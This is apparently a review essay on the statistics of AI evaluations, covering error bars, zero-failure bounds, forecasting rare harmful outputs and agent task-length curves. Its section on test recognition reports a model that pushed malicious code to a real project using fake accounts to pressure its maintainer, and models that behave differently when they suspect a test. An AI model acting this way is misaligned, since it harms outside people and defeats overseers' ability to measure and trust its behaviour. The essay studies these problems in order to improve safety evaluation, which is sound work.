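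Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested one small model and found a correlation of 0.74 between school maths problems built from the same template. For SWE-bench Verified, where AI systems repair real software, the typical correlation between tasks from the same code repository was only about 0.04. The usual 95% interval, which ignores this grouping, contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 maths problems from 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with 100 problems from ten templates, though it was just as wide.

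Grouped questions don't always call for a wider error bar. Qiu grouped the problems of another maths benchmark by subject and difficulty and found a correlation of 0.40 within groups. But when every version of the test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the usual 95% interval contained the true score 99% of the time. Grouping adds uncertainty only if the groups in the test are chosen at random. Spreading a test evenly over most of the available groups can make its scores more precise. Scores on 40 SWE-bench tasks from eight repositories varied 4% less than scores on 40 tasks chosen at random.

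### Asking the same question again

Language models answer with some randomness, so evaluators often ask each question several times. Let V be the variance of the model's chance of success from one question to another, and W the average variance of its answers to a single question. With K answers to each of n questions, the variance of the average score is

(V + W/K) / n

More answers shrink only W/K. They show more precisely how the model does on these questions, but not how it would do on others.

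In one of Miller's examples, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. The variance in that chance across questions is then 1/12, and the average variance of answers to the same question is 1/6. Asking 100 questions ten times each gives as much information as asking 250 questions once, and further repeats can't raise that figure above 300. An analyst who treats the 1,000 answers as independent gets an error bar half as wide as it should be.

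Some researchers now explicitly avoid treating related answers as independent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Repeats help more when the evaluator cares only about the questions in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed benchmark, V drops out of the formula because the questions are not randomly sampled. In Miller's example, the correct error bar for a single round of answers is then 18% narrower than the usual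 one, and repeats can shrink it towards zero. NIST's announcement, *New Report*, includes real data from a set of hard science questions, for which the usual bar is also too wide when measuring fixed-benchmark accuracy. Safety evaluators can seldom justify the narrower bar, because users will not limit themselves to the test's prompts.

### Small tests and few groups

The second assumption, that the test is large enough, can fail even at 100 questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions each, with the true accuracy equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100%. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time.

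Bowyer and colleagues call the results for small tests "fairly catastrophic", which is too strong for this figure. Coverage of 92.5% corresponds to error bars about 9% too narrow, a much smaller error than clustering causes in most of the examples above. But 92.5% is an average, and the formula does much worse when a model is almost always right or almost always wrong. A model with a true accuracy of 99% has a 37% chance of answering all 100 questions correctly. When it does, the usual interval has zero width and misses the true accuracy, so overall the interval contains the true accuracy only about 63% of the time.

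Their Bayesian alternative treats every accuracy as equally likely before the test. After S right answers to N questions, the probability distribution for the accuracy is a beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is its middle 95%. For 20 right answers out of 20, this gives 84% to 99.9%, while the usual formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. The Wilson interval, from 1927, gives almost the same result as the Bayesian one and did about as well in the simulations.

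For grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues use a Bayesian model in which each group's accuracy varies around an overall accuracy. On small grouped tests, it was the only method they tried whose intervals contained the true value as often as they should. The methods that failed included Miller's clustered formula. The comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian model, because they generated the data from the same assumptions that the model makes. When they changed those assumptions, the Bayesian methods generally still did no worse than the usual ones.

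Clustered formulas fail when a test has few groups, because they use only those groups to estimate how much groups differ. The estimate is then erratic and usually too low. With only one group, the scores' deviations from the average add up to zero, so Miller's formula gives a standard error of exactly zero.

Qiu tested a related method that resamples whole groups. When 40 SWE-bench tasks came from eight repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. That fell to 82% with four repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a customary minimum of about 50 groups. They note that with 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gives them 8% to 12% of the time.

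Evaluators can avoid the problem by taking r from earlier results and multiplying the usual error bar by the square root of the design effect. In Qiu's tests, 95% intervals corrected this way contained the true value between 93% and 98% of the time, even with a single repository. The correction worked less well when a model needed only one success in 16 attempts to pass a question. In that case, the intervals contained the true value as little as 76% of the time.

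All of these methods require knowing which questions belong together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) presents a Bayesian model that infers the groups from the prompts, and finds that the usual methods consistently overstate the number of independent samples.

Some errors affect every question on a test at once. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists prompt wording, the randomness setting and the choice of AI judge as sources of such errors, and warns that ignoring them does more harm as the test grows. Suppose, for illustration, that the prompt wording shifts the whole score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. For a model with 75% accuracy, the usual 95% interval then contains the true accuracy about 73% of the time with 1,000 questions, but only 11% of the time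 with 100,000, because adding questions narrows the interval without reducing the shift.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Correlation makes a comparison more precise when two models answer the same questions. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

If both models tend to miss the same questions, the covariance of their scores is positive and the variance of the difference falls. Suppose model A gets 75% of 1,000 independent questions right and model B gets 72%. Treating the two scores as uncorrelated gives A a 3-point lead with a margin of error of 3.9 points, so B could be the better model. If their answers have a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error falls to 2.7 points and the lead is statistically significant.

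Miller calls the reduction in error from pairing "free" and recommends pairing wherever possible. In an example with equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, Miller reports that pairing cuts the variance by a third, but the formula gives a half. Correcting this mistake lowers the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point difference in that example from 969 to about 730.

Published leaderboards rarely allow a paired comparison, because they give only total scores. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, re-examined nine older models on MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark with 14,042 questions. After correcting for multiple comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. One was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o, which is about 2.2 standard errors without pairing and would be about 3.1 if the two models' answers had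 a correlation of 0.5.

Pairing removes the effect of question difficulty that the models share, but one model may still be better at particular groups of questions. The differences within a group are then correlated, so the clustering correction is still needed. In *DiagnosticIQ*, comparing the top models question by question made the p-values about three times too small. Comparing them rule by rule instead showed no significant difference in any of the four closest pairs.

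Correcting for clustering can still leave a study's main results intact. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) used up to 2,700 biographical profiles, each with answers to up to 116 survey questions. After correcting for repeated profiles and questions, the large effect of ideology remained, but several small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant.

The choice of interval method also matters for small paired tests. Arawjo (2026) simulated paired right-or-wrong scores in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* and found that a simpler, faster formula had better worst-case coverage than the Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the observed scores and are popular with AI researchers, were almost always too narrow on tests with fewer than 100 questions.

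### Tests that find no failures

A safety test with no failures makes the usual formula useless, since the error bar is zero however few trials there were. A better approach is to ask how high the failure rate could be before a clean result became surprising. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

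(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which holds when p is small. For 3,000 trials the limit is 0.1%. The Bayesian method gives almost the same limit, about 3/(n + 1).

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to tests in which evaluators try to provoke harmful answers. No failures in 520 prompts gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate. Very short tests prove almost nothing. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), an audit of damage by AI agents, a task with no damage in eight runs has an upper limit of 36.9%. That limit leaves 2.5% in each tail of the distribution, and putting the full 5% in a single tail lowers it to 31%.

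Suppose the 3,000 trials are 150 groups of 20 similar prompts, with r = 0.3 as before. The effective sample size is then 3,000/6.7, or 448, and the limit becomes 3/448, or 0.67%, nearly seven times the original.

Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only approximate, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each group has its own failure rate drawn from a beta distribution. For these numbers, that model gives about 0.35% instead of 0.67%. The answers differ because a correlation of 0.3 doesn't determine how failures are spread over the groups. The 0.67% is roughly the worst case, in which a group has either no failures or about seven. Under the beta-binomial model, some groups have a single failure and a few have many, so more groups contain at least one failure for the same overall rate. A test with no failures is therefore stronger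 evidence of a low rate.

| 3,000 trials with no failures | Equivalent independent trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All trials independent | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 150 groups, r = 0.3, beta-binomial model | about 860 | 0.35% |
| 150 groups, r = 0.3, worst case | 448 | 0.67% |
| 150 groups that fail or pass as a whole | 150 | 2.0% |

When a test produces no failures, an evaluator can't tell from it which row applies, because r can't be estimated from results that are all the same. The estimate has to come from other data, perhaps from an earlier model that failed more often on the same prompts. Even the right row applies only to prompts like those in the test, and prompts in real use may differ.

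Kaur argues against dismissing such tests altogether. If a harm occurs in 1% of answers, 299 independent prompts are enough to leave less than a 5% chance of missing it. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, is larger than that, but the clustering described above raises the requirement to about 2,000 prompts in the worst case. For a harm that occurs once in 10,000 answers, a test needs about 30,000 prompts even if they are independent.

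The count also depends on what the evaluator treats as one trial. For the older model Claude 2, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. As Kaur notes, this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of such prompts. But the model answered each prompt five times. Dividing 4 by the 1,640 responses would give 0.24%, which is wrong because 4 is the number of prompts, not responses. Readers can't work out the share of harmful responses, which matters more to users, from the published figures.

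Kaur similarly counts an expert's campaign of 100 attempts, each building on the last, as one trial, but that trial can still provide strong evidence. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, its failure is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 harmless answers in a test meant to distinguish a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%.

### What evaluators report

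*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and only 17% chose any of their questions at random. The review period ended just as Miller's paper appeared, so these figures provide a baseline but can't show whether Miller's advice had any effect.

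Since then, free software has made the corrections easy to apply, NIST has published guidance, and papers such as *DiagnosticIQ* report effective sample sizes. But Chandrahas wrote in July 2026 that reporting a single score without an error bar was still the dominant practice, and Arawjo found in September that two popular commercial evaluation tools offered no measure of uncertainty. Chandrahas and Arawjo have both built software to provide such measures, and neither repeated the count by Bean and colleagues.

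Safety disclosures seem to have changed least. In a preliminary review of nine of them, Kaur found only one result that gave exact numbers of both failures and trials, and none that gave the information needed to correct for clustering.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined one zero or near-zero result from each of several developers, which is too few to show how common any practice is. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task, so it is weak evidence about other tasks. Anthropic's result counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and Google's counted challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts at each. Neither the number of tasks nor the number of attempts can simply be used as n in the 3/n rule. Some developers report "0%" without giving the number of trials or a rounding rule, which doesn't establish that there were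 no failures. If the figure is rounded to the nearest whole per cent, 14 failures in 3,000 trials would also be reported as 0%.

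## Forecasting rare failures from a limited test

By the 3/n rule, a test of 3,000 independent prompts with no failures still allows a failure rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million failures in a billion queries. Developers can't run a billion test queries before each release. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, proposed a way to predict the worst behaviour in a large deployment from a test hundreds of times smaller, even if the model passes every test query.

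Jones and colleagues replace each query's pass or fail result with a probability. A query that led to a refusal in the test might still lead to a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability and can estimate it by asking the same query many times. For one specific sentence, they can also calculate it by multiplying the probabilities the model assigns to each word given the words before it. Two queries that both pass may have elicitation probabilities of one in 10,000 and one in a trillion, and the first is much more informative about what could happen at scale.

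### Extrapolating the largest values

Extreme value theory does for the largest values in a sample what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take n independent draws from one unchanging distribution. If their maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed distribution as n grows, the probability that it is at most x must have the form

G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ))

The number γ describes the tail. If it is positive, the tail is a power law with exponent 1/γ. If it is negative, the values have an upper bound. If it is zero, the formula becomes exp(−e^(−x)), the Gumbel distribution, which is the limit for the normal, exponential and lognormal distributions.

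A companion result is that the values above a high threshold approximately follow a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution, with the same γ. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that only the few largest observations help with this kind of extrapolation, so the effective sample size is much smaller than the number of observations.

Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, s = −ln(−ln p), and assume that γ is zero for these scores. Far enough into the tail, the share of queries above a score then falls exponentially, so its logarithm is a straight line:

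ln(share of queries above s) = A − B × s

They fit A and B to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the share to 1/n and converting back gives Q(n), the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds:

−ln Q(n) = e^(−A/B) × n^(−1/B)

Suppose that one test query in 100 has a chance above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a chance above one in 10,000. Then −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2, as n grows tenfold. The formula implies that each further tenfold increase removes a third of what remains, which gives 6.1 at 10,000 queries, 4.1 at 100,000 and 2.7 at a million. The worst query in a million would therefore have about a 6.5% chance of producing the harmful answer, compared with about 0.01% for the worst query in a test of 1,000.

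The choice of γ = 0 rests partly on an analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. The analogy doesn't prove the choice is right, so the method has to be judged by its forecasts.

### How accurate the forecasts were

A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. Jones and colleagues drew test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries from this pool and used them to forecast results for larger sets from the same pool, which stood in for deployment. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores rather than a line to the ten highest. The table shows the typical factor by which each method's forecasts were off.

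| Quantity | Extreme value forecast | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | about 50 | about 240 |
| Share of queries above a dangerous threshold | about 6 | about 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer in 10,000 to 500,000 queries | about 20 | about 330 |

The typical miss was by a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. Many of those misses have little practical importance because the probabilities are tiny, and the average absolute error was below 2 percentage points. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the typical miss from a factor of about 100 to about 22.

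Forecasts from the bell curve were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme value method. The extreme value method's tendency to overestimate is the better bias for a safety forecast, though Jones and colleagues found in a related experiment that the overestimate grew the further ahead they forecast.

They also tested whether 100,000 different instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers need a forecast for questions where no instruction in the test had pushed the probability above 50%, and on those the errors were 14 and 18 points, respectively.

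### A regular tail and independent queries

None of these experiments extrapolated more than three powers of ten beyond the test. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six powers of ten, and small errors in γ grow quickly over that distance, although Jones and colleagues write that reaching billions of queries "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. The three curves in the next table agree exactly on the two values from the earlier example.

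| Number of queries | Worst query's chance, γ = −0.2 | γ = 0 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 0.0001% | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.2% | 1.7% | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.4% | 6.5% | 71% |
| 1 billion | 0.8% | 45% | almost 100% |

Ten scores are too few to distinguish these curves, because an estimate of γ from ten values has a standard error of about 0.3. A slightly negative γ would explain the tendency to overestimate at longer range, but so could noise in the fit.

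The tail may also behave differently beyond the range that the test sampled. Suppose one query in 100,000 is in a language that the model's safety training didn't cover, and the model fails on half of these queries and on one in a billion of the rest. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none in that language. A million real queries would include about ten, which would cause about five failures, and no curve fitted to the ordinary queries could predict them.

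Real queries are not independent either, because people copy one another and try again. If a million queries consist of 10,000 different ones sent 100 times each, the riskiest query is the worst of 10,000, not of a million. In the Gumbel example, this lowers its chance of producing a harmful answer on each attempt from 6.5% to 0.2%. But over 100 attempts, it has a 19% chance of producing at least one. Harm would also come in bursts, because people repeat queries that work.

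Dependence between test and deployment data can make a forecasting method look better than it is. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies extreme value theory to 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, randomly assigning 30% of the paraphrases to the test and 70% to "deployment". If the split ignored which request each paraphrase came from, almost every request would appear in both sets. Success would then show that the method can forecast failures on new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than forecasting them on new requests.

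*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, instead of changing the forecast, so that an extreme value method can better predict the model's highest risk scores. This could make the tail more regular, but a developer would still have to check that it stays regular on queries unlike those in training.

### Why an average failure rate is not enough

If a single query fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of no failure in k independent attempts is (1 − p)^k, the same formula that underlies the 3/n rule. This chance falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 1%, it is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

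When researchers averaged over many queries, however, the share of queries without a success fell only as a power of the number of attempts, both for maths problems and for attempts to get past a model's safeguards. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) attributed the difference to variation in p between queries.

Let f(p) be the density of queries with chance p. The share of queries still without a failure is the average of (1 − p)^k over this density. After many attempts almost all the survivors have a very small p, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose that it is C × p^(b − 1) there, where a b below 1 means that queries pile up near zero. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting u = kp gives

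∫ C × p^(b − 1) × e^(−kp) dp = C × k^(−b) × ∫ u^(b − 1) × e^(−u) du = C × Γ(b) × k^(−b)

Each query's survival probability falls exponentially with k, but the average across queries falls as k to the power −b. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions the average can follow a power law only if the distribution of per-query probabilities has this shape near zero.

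The next table compares two sets of queries with the same average failure rate of 1%. In the second set, the queries' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution with b = 0.5.

| Attempts at each query | Still no failure, every query at 1% | Still no failure, chances vary around 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 99% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |
| 100 | 37% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 22% |
| 10,000 | practically 0% | 7% |

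A test with one attempt per query can't distinguish the two sets. An analyst who extrapolates from it by assuming that every query is equally risky will greatly overestimate how many queries a persistent attacker can eventually get through. An analyst who makes the same assumption but works backwards from the 22% will underestimate the failure rate per attempt, putting it at 0.15%, less than a sixth of the true average. The number of attempts before the first failure has a tail exponent of b, so when b is 0.5, the average is infinite and useless as a summary. Variation of this kind also matters for failure rates within one long task.

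Schaeffer and colleagues checked the explanation on existing data from small models attempting 128 maths problems and larger models facing 159 harmful requests. On each individual problem or request, the curve was exponential, as expected. Llama 3 8B was the only model whose average did not follow a power law, as the theory predicts. Every request succeeded against it within the available attempts, so it had no large group of requests with very small chances of success.

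This evidence is limited because nobody can measure a chance of compliance much smaller than one over the number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues know how many requests fall below that level and fit a curve to cover them. If the model would never comply with some of those requests, the share of all requests it has not yet complied with would level off instead of continuing to fall, but the data before that point would look the same.

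The average failure rate, m, is enough for one common estimate, the chance of no failures at all. If n different queries arrive independently and users ask each one only once, that chance is (1 − m)^n, however much the chance of failure varies between queries. But m is hard to measure, because a rare group of queries, like those in the neglected language above, can account for nearly all of it and be absent from the test.

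### When the queries change

Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the kinds of queries change between test and deployment. They hoped that past queries would often represent future ones, but noted that attackers adapt to a model and that users find new purposes for it. In the Gumbel example, if queries in the dangerous tail become 100 times more common, the worst of a million queries will be as bad as the worst of 100 million was before, and its chance of producing the failure will rise from 6.5% to 30%.

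*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations with a new model and counts undesirable answers. OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, then compared them with what GPT-5.4 Thinking did after release. According to *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), a summary of the work, the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten.

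One of the comparisons tests stationarity directly, because the rival forecast assumed that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as in the previous model. Replaying conversations beat that forecast for only three of the nine behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and for eight of the 11 whose rate changed more. Assuming no change therefore worked well when rates changed little, but more than half of the behaviours changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

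Replaying old conversations still assumes that people will ask the new model similar things, and the paper lists changes in the conversations as one of the method's two sources of error. The method also can't measure the rates of very rare events. In a related study, OpenAI used about 100,000 public conversations, for which the 3/n rule gives a limit of 0.003%. A billion queries at that rate would produce 30,000 cases.

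### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently depending on whether it thinks it is being tested. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

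*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured how often eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 100 simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. Every exercise began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so this rate is conditional on that history and doesn't give the chance of an attack in an ordinary task. The rates for later Anthropic models were much lower, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. The rates for OpenAI's models rose from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra.

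The later Anthropic models also wrote in their reasoning that the exercise might be a test of their alignment much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore decline to attribute the fall in attacks to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the fall.

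Suppose a model never attacks when it recognises the test. If it otherwise attacks in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did, it would have to recognise the test in 98% of runs for recognition alone to bring the overall rate down to 1%. If it recognises the test in 80% of runs, an overall rate of 1% means it attacks in 5% of the remaining runs, which is five times the overall rate but still much lower than 60%.

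The written reasoning isn't enough to tell which case applies, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers mentioned alignment, whereas it had raised the possibility unprompted in 2% of runs. Some of that gap may exist because the question invites the model to look for a hidden purpose.

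When the later Anthropic models held back, their reasoning mostly described the attack as harmful or outside the task. This is some evidence of real restraint, although a model that suspects an alignment test could give the same reasons. Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 instead cited mostly practical obstacles, so GPT-5.5's rate of zero might rise in a setting where attacking is easier.

A test can also overstate risk if the model recognizes it, because the model may attack targets it believes are simulated but leave real ones alone. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described the results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of runs, which makes its 32% result hard to interpret. But believing that targets are simulated doesn't reliably prevent real harm. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer whom it described as simulated.

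The AISI results therefore show that behaviour in this kind of test improved across Anthropic's models, but not how much of that improvement carries over to real use. Extreme value theory can't correct for this, because the elicitation probabilities it extrapolates would also come from a model that behaves differently when tested.

### Drifting risk and the average of the worst cases

Some methods from 2026 drop the assumption that risk stays constant. In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) treat risk as a hidden quantity that drifts slowly as a system's data, hardware and model change. Their method predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings, compares the prediction with what happens, and updates its risk estimate. They prove guarantees under stated assumptions and give an illustrative example, but don't validate the method on deployment data.

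Allowing for drift makes rare failures harder to rule out, because old data count for less. A monitor that uses only the latest 30,000 answers can't put the upper limit on the failure rate below 0.01%, even if every answer has been harmless for years.

Other researchers keep the test fixed but report its worst results separately. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 901 socially sensitive prompts to 11 models and had three language models score the answers for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. They report each model's average score over all prompts and over its worst 5%. Financial analysts call the second measure conditional value at risk.

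This tail average can expose a model that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible. In Abhishek and colleagues' data, it ranks the 11 models in the same order as the plain average does, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are adjacent, swap places. They write that the tail scores separate the models more widely than the averages do. The differences between tail scores are larger, but the ratio of the highest score to the lowest is smaller, at about 5 for the tail and about 14 for the average.

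The combined score also treats the four kinds of harm like independent chances of failure, so four scores of 0.5 become a combined harm of 0.94. If all four scores reflect the same bad sentence, the formula counts one problem four times. Abhishek and colleagues call the formula a heuristic and say that SHARP doesn't estimate how often harm occurs in the real world. The worst 5% of 901 prompts is only about 45 prompts, too few to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million queries.

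## Success rates on long tasks and the constant failure rate

An AI agent working alone on a long task must complete many steps, and one unrepaired mistake can ruin the result. If the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of work, a single measurement is enough to predict its success rate on a task of any length. Such predictions would help people judge when an agent could carry out a dangerous task, or when they could trust it with a critical one.

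### Measuring tasks in human time

The measurements come from the evaluator METR. Its March 2025 paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster.

METR gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of the same tasks against the clock. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. If T is the 50% length, the chance of success on a task of length t is

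S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The best agent in the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% length of 59 minutes and an 80% length of 15 minutes. The 50% length of the best agents was doubling about every seven months.

Agents have since become too capable for the test to measure reliably more than once. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded it from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Cotra's (2026) *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* reported that by March, Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% length of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR eventually warned on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

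METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and that the best agents can now finish work that takes a person about a week. The length of task the best agents can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

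### Ord's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose a task consists of n equal steps, the agent must pass them all, and it passes each with probability q whatever happened before. Its chance of success is then q^n, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance. In terms of the 50% length,

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with T as the half-life. Taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds with probability p:

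t = T × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

If an agent has a constant failure rate and succeeds on half of tasks of length T, it will succeed on 80% of tasks of length 0.32T and 99% of tasks of length T/69. For example, an agent with a 50% success rate on 40-hour tasks, about one work week, would have an 80% success rate on tasks of nearly 13 hours and a 99% success rate on tasks of 35 minutes.

The formula assumes that steps fail independently. It also assumes that the failure rate per minute of human time is constant within each task and across tasks, which is a form of stationarity.

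Ord drew constant-failure-rate curves over METR's results and judged that they fitted about as well as the logistic curves, with one fewer parameter. He presented this as a rough regularity and called for a formal test. METR's paper already contained signs of a mismatch. The task length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was a quarter to a sixth of the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time, while a constant failure rate implies about a third.

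A constant failure rate fitted the human results much worse. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord gave the constant-rate prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but squaring the success rate each time the task length doubles gives 0.4%, so the human results were much further from the prediction than he wrote.

### Letting the rate fall

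The Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last, adds one number to Ord's formula:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if the shape k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. The next table compares three curves with the same 50% length. The slope of 0.8 in the last row is typical of METR's recent fits.

| Curve | 80% length | 99% length | Success at 4T | Success at 10T |
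|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | T/3.1 | T/69 | 6% | 0.1% |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | T/6.6 | T/1,160 | 20% | 6% |
| Logistic, β = 0.8 | T/5.7 | T/310 | 25% | 14% |

If the Weibull curve is right, assuming a constant failure rate overestimates agents' success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. For the agent with a 50% length of 40 hours, switching from the constant rate to the Weibull curve reduces the 99% length from 35 minutes to two minutes and more than triples the chance of success on a four-week task.

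In January, Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. This persuaded Ord to give up the assumption of a constant failure rate. In February, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that a better fit alone would not have been decisive, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but that the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model.

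The data help much less in choosing between the Weibull and the logistic curve. Hamilton's comparison favoured each curve for seven AI models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured the logistic. The curves nearly coincide where METR has most of its data and diverge at the ends. By Ord's reading of Hamilton's fits, the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time is about one-twentieth as long under the Weibull as under the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he considers it more plausible a priori, but he calls 99% lengths "deeply uncertain". Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at very high success rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

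Even when both curves are logistic, a difference in slope can reverse the ranking of two models. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time on tasks of 664 minutes, and Gemini 3 Pro on tasks of 218 minutes. But Opus has the flatter curve, and extending both curves to 99% success gives task lengths of about 20 seconds for Opus and over two minutes for Gemini. Nobody has measured either 99% figure, and the slopes are uncertain, so the reversal is a reason to distrust the extrapolation and is only weak evidence about which model is more reliable.

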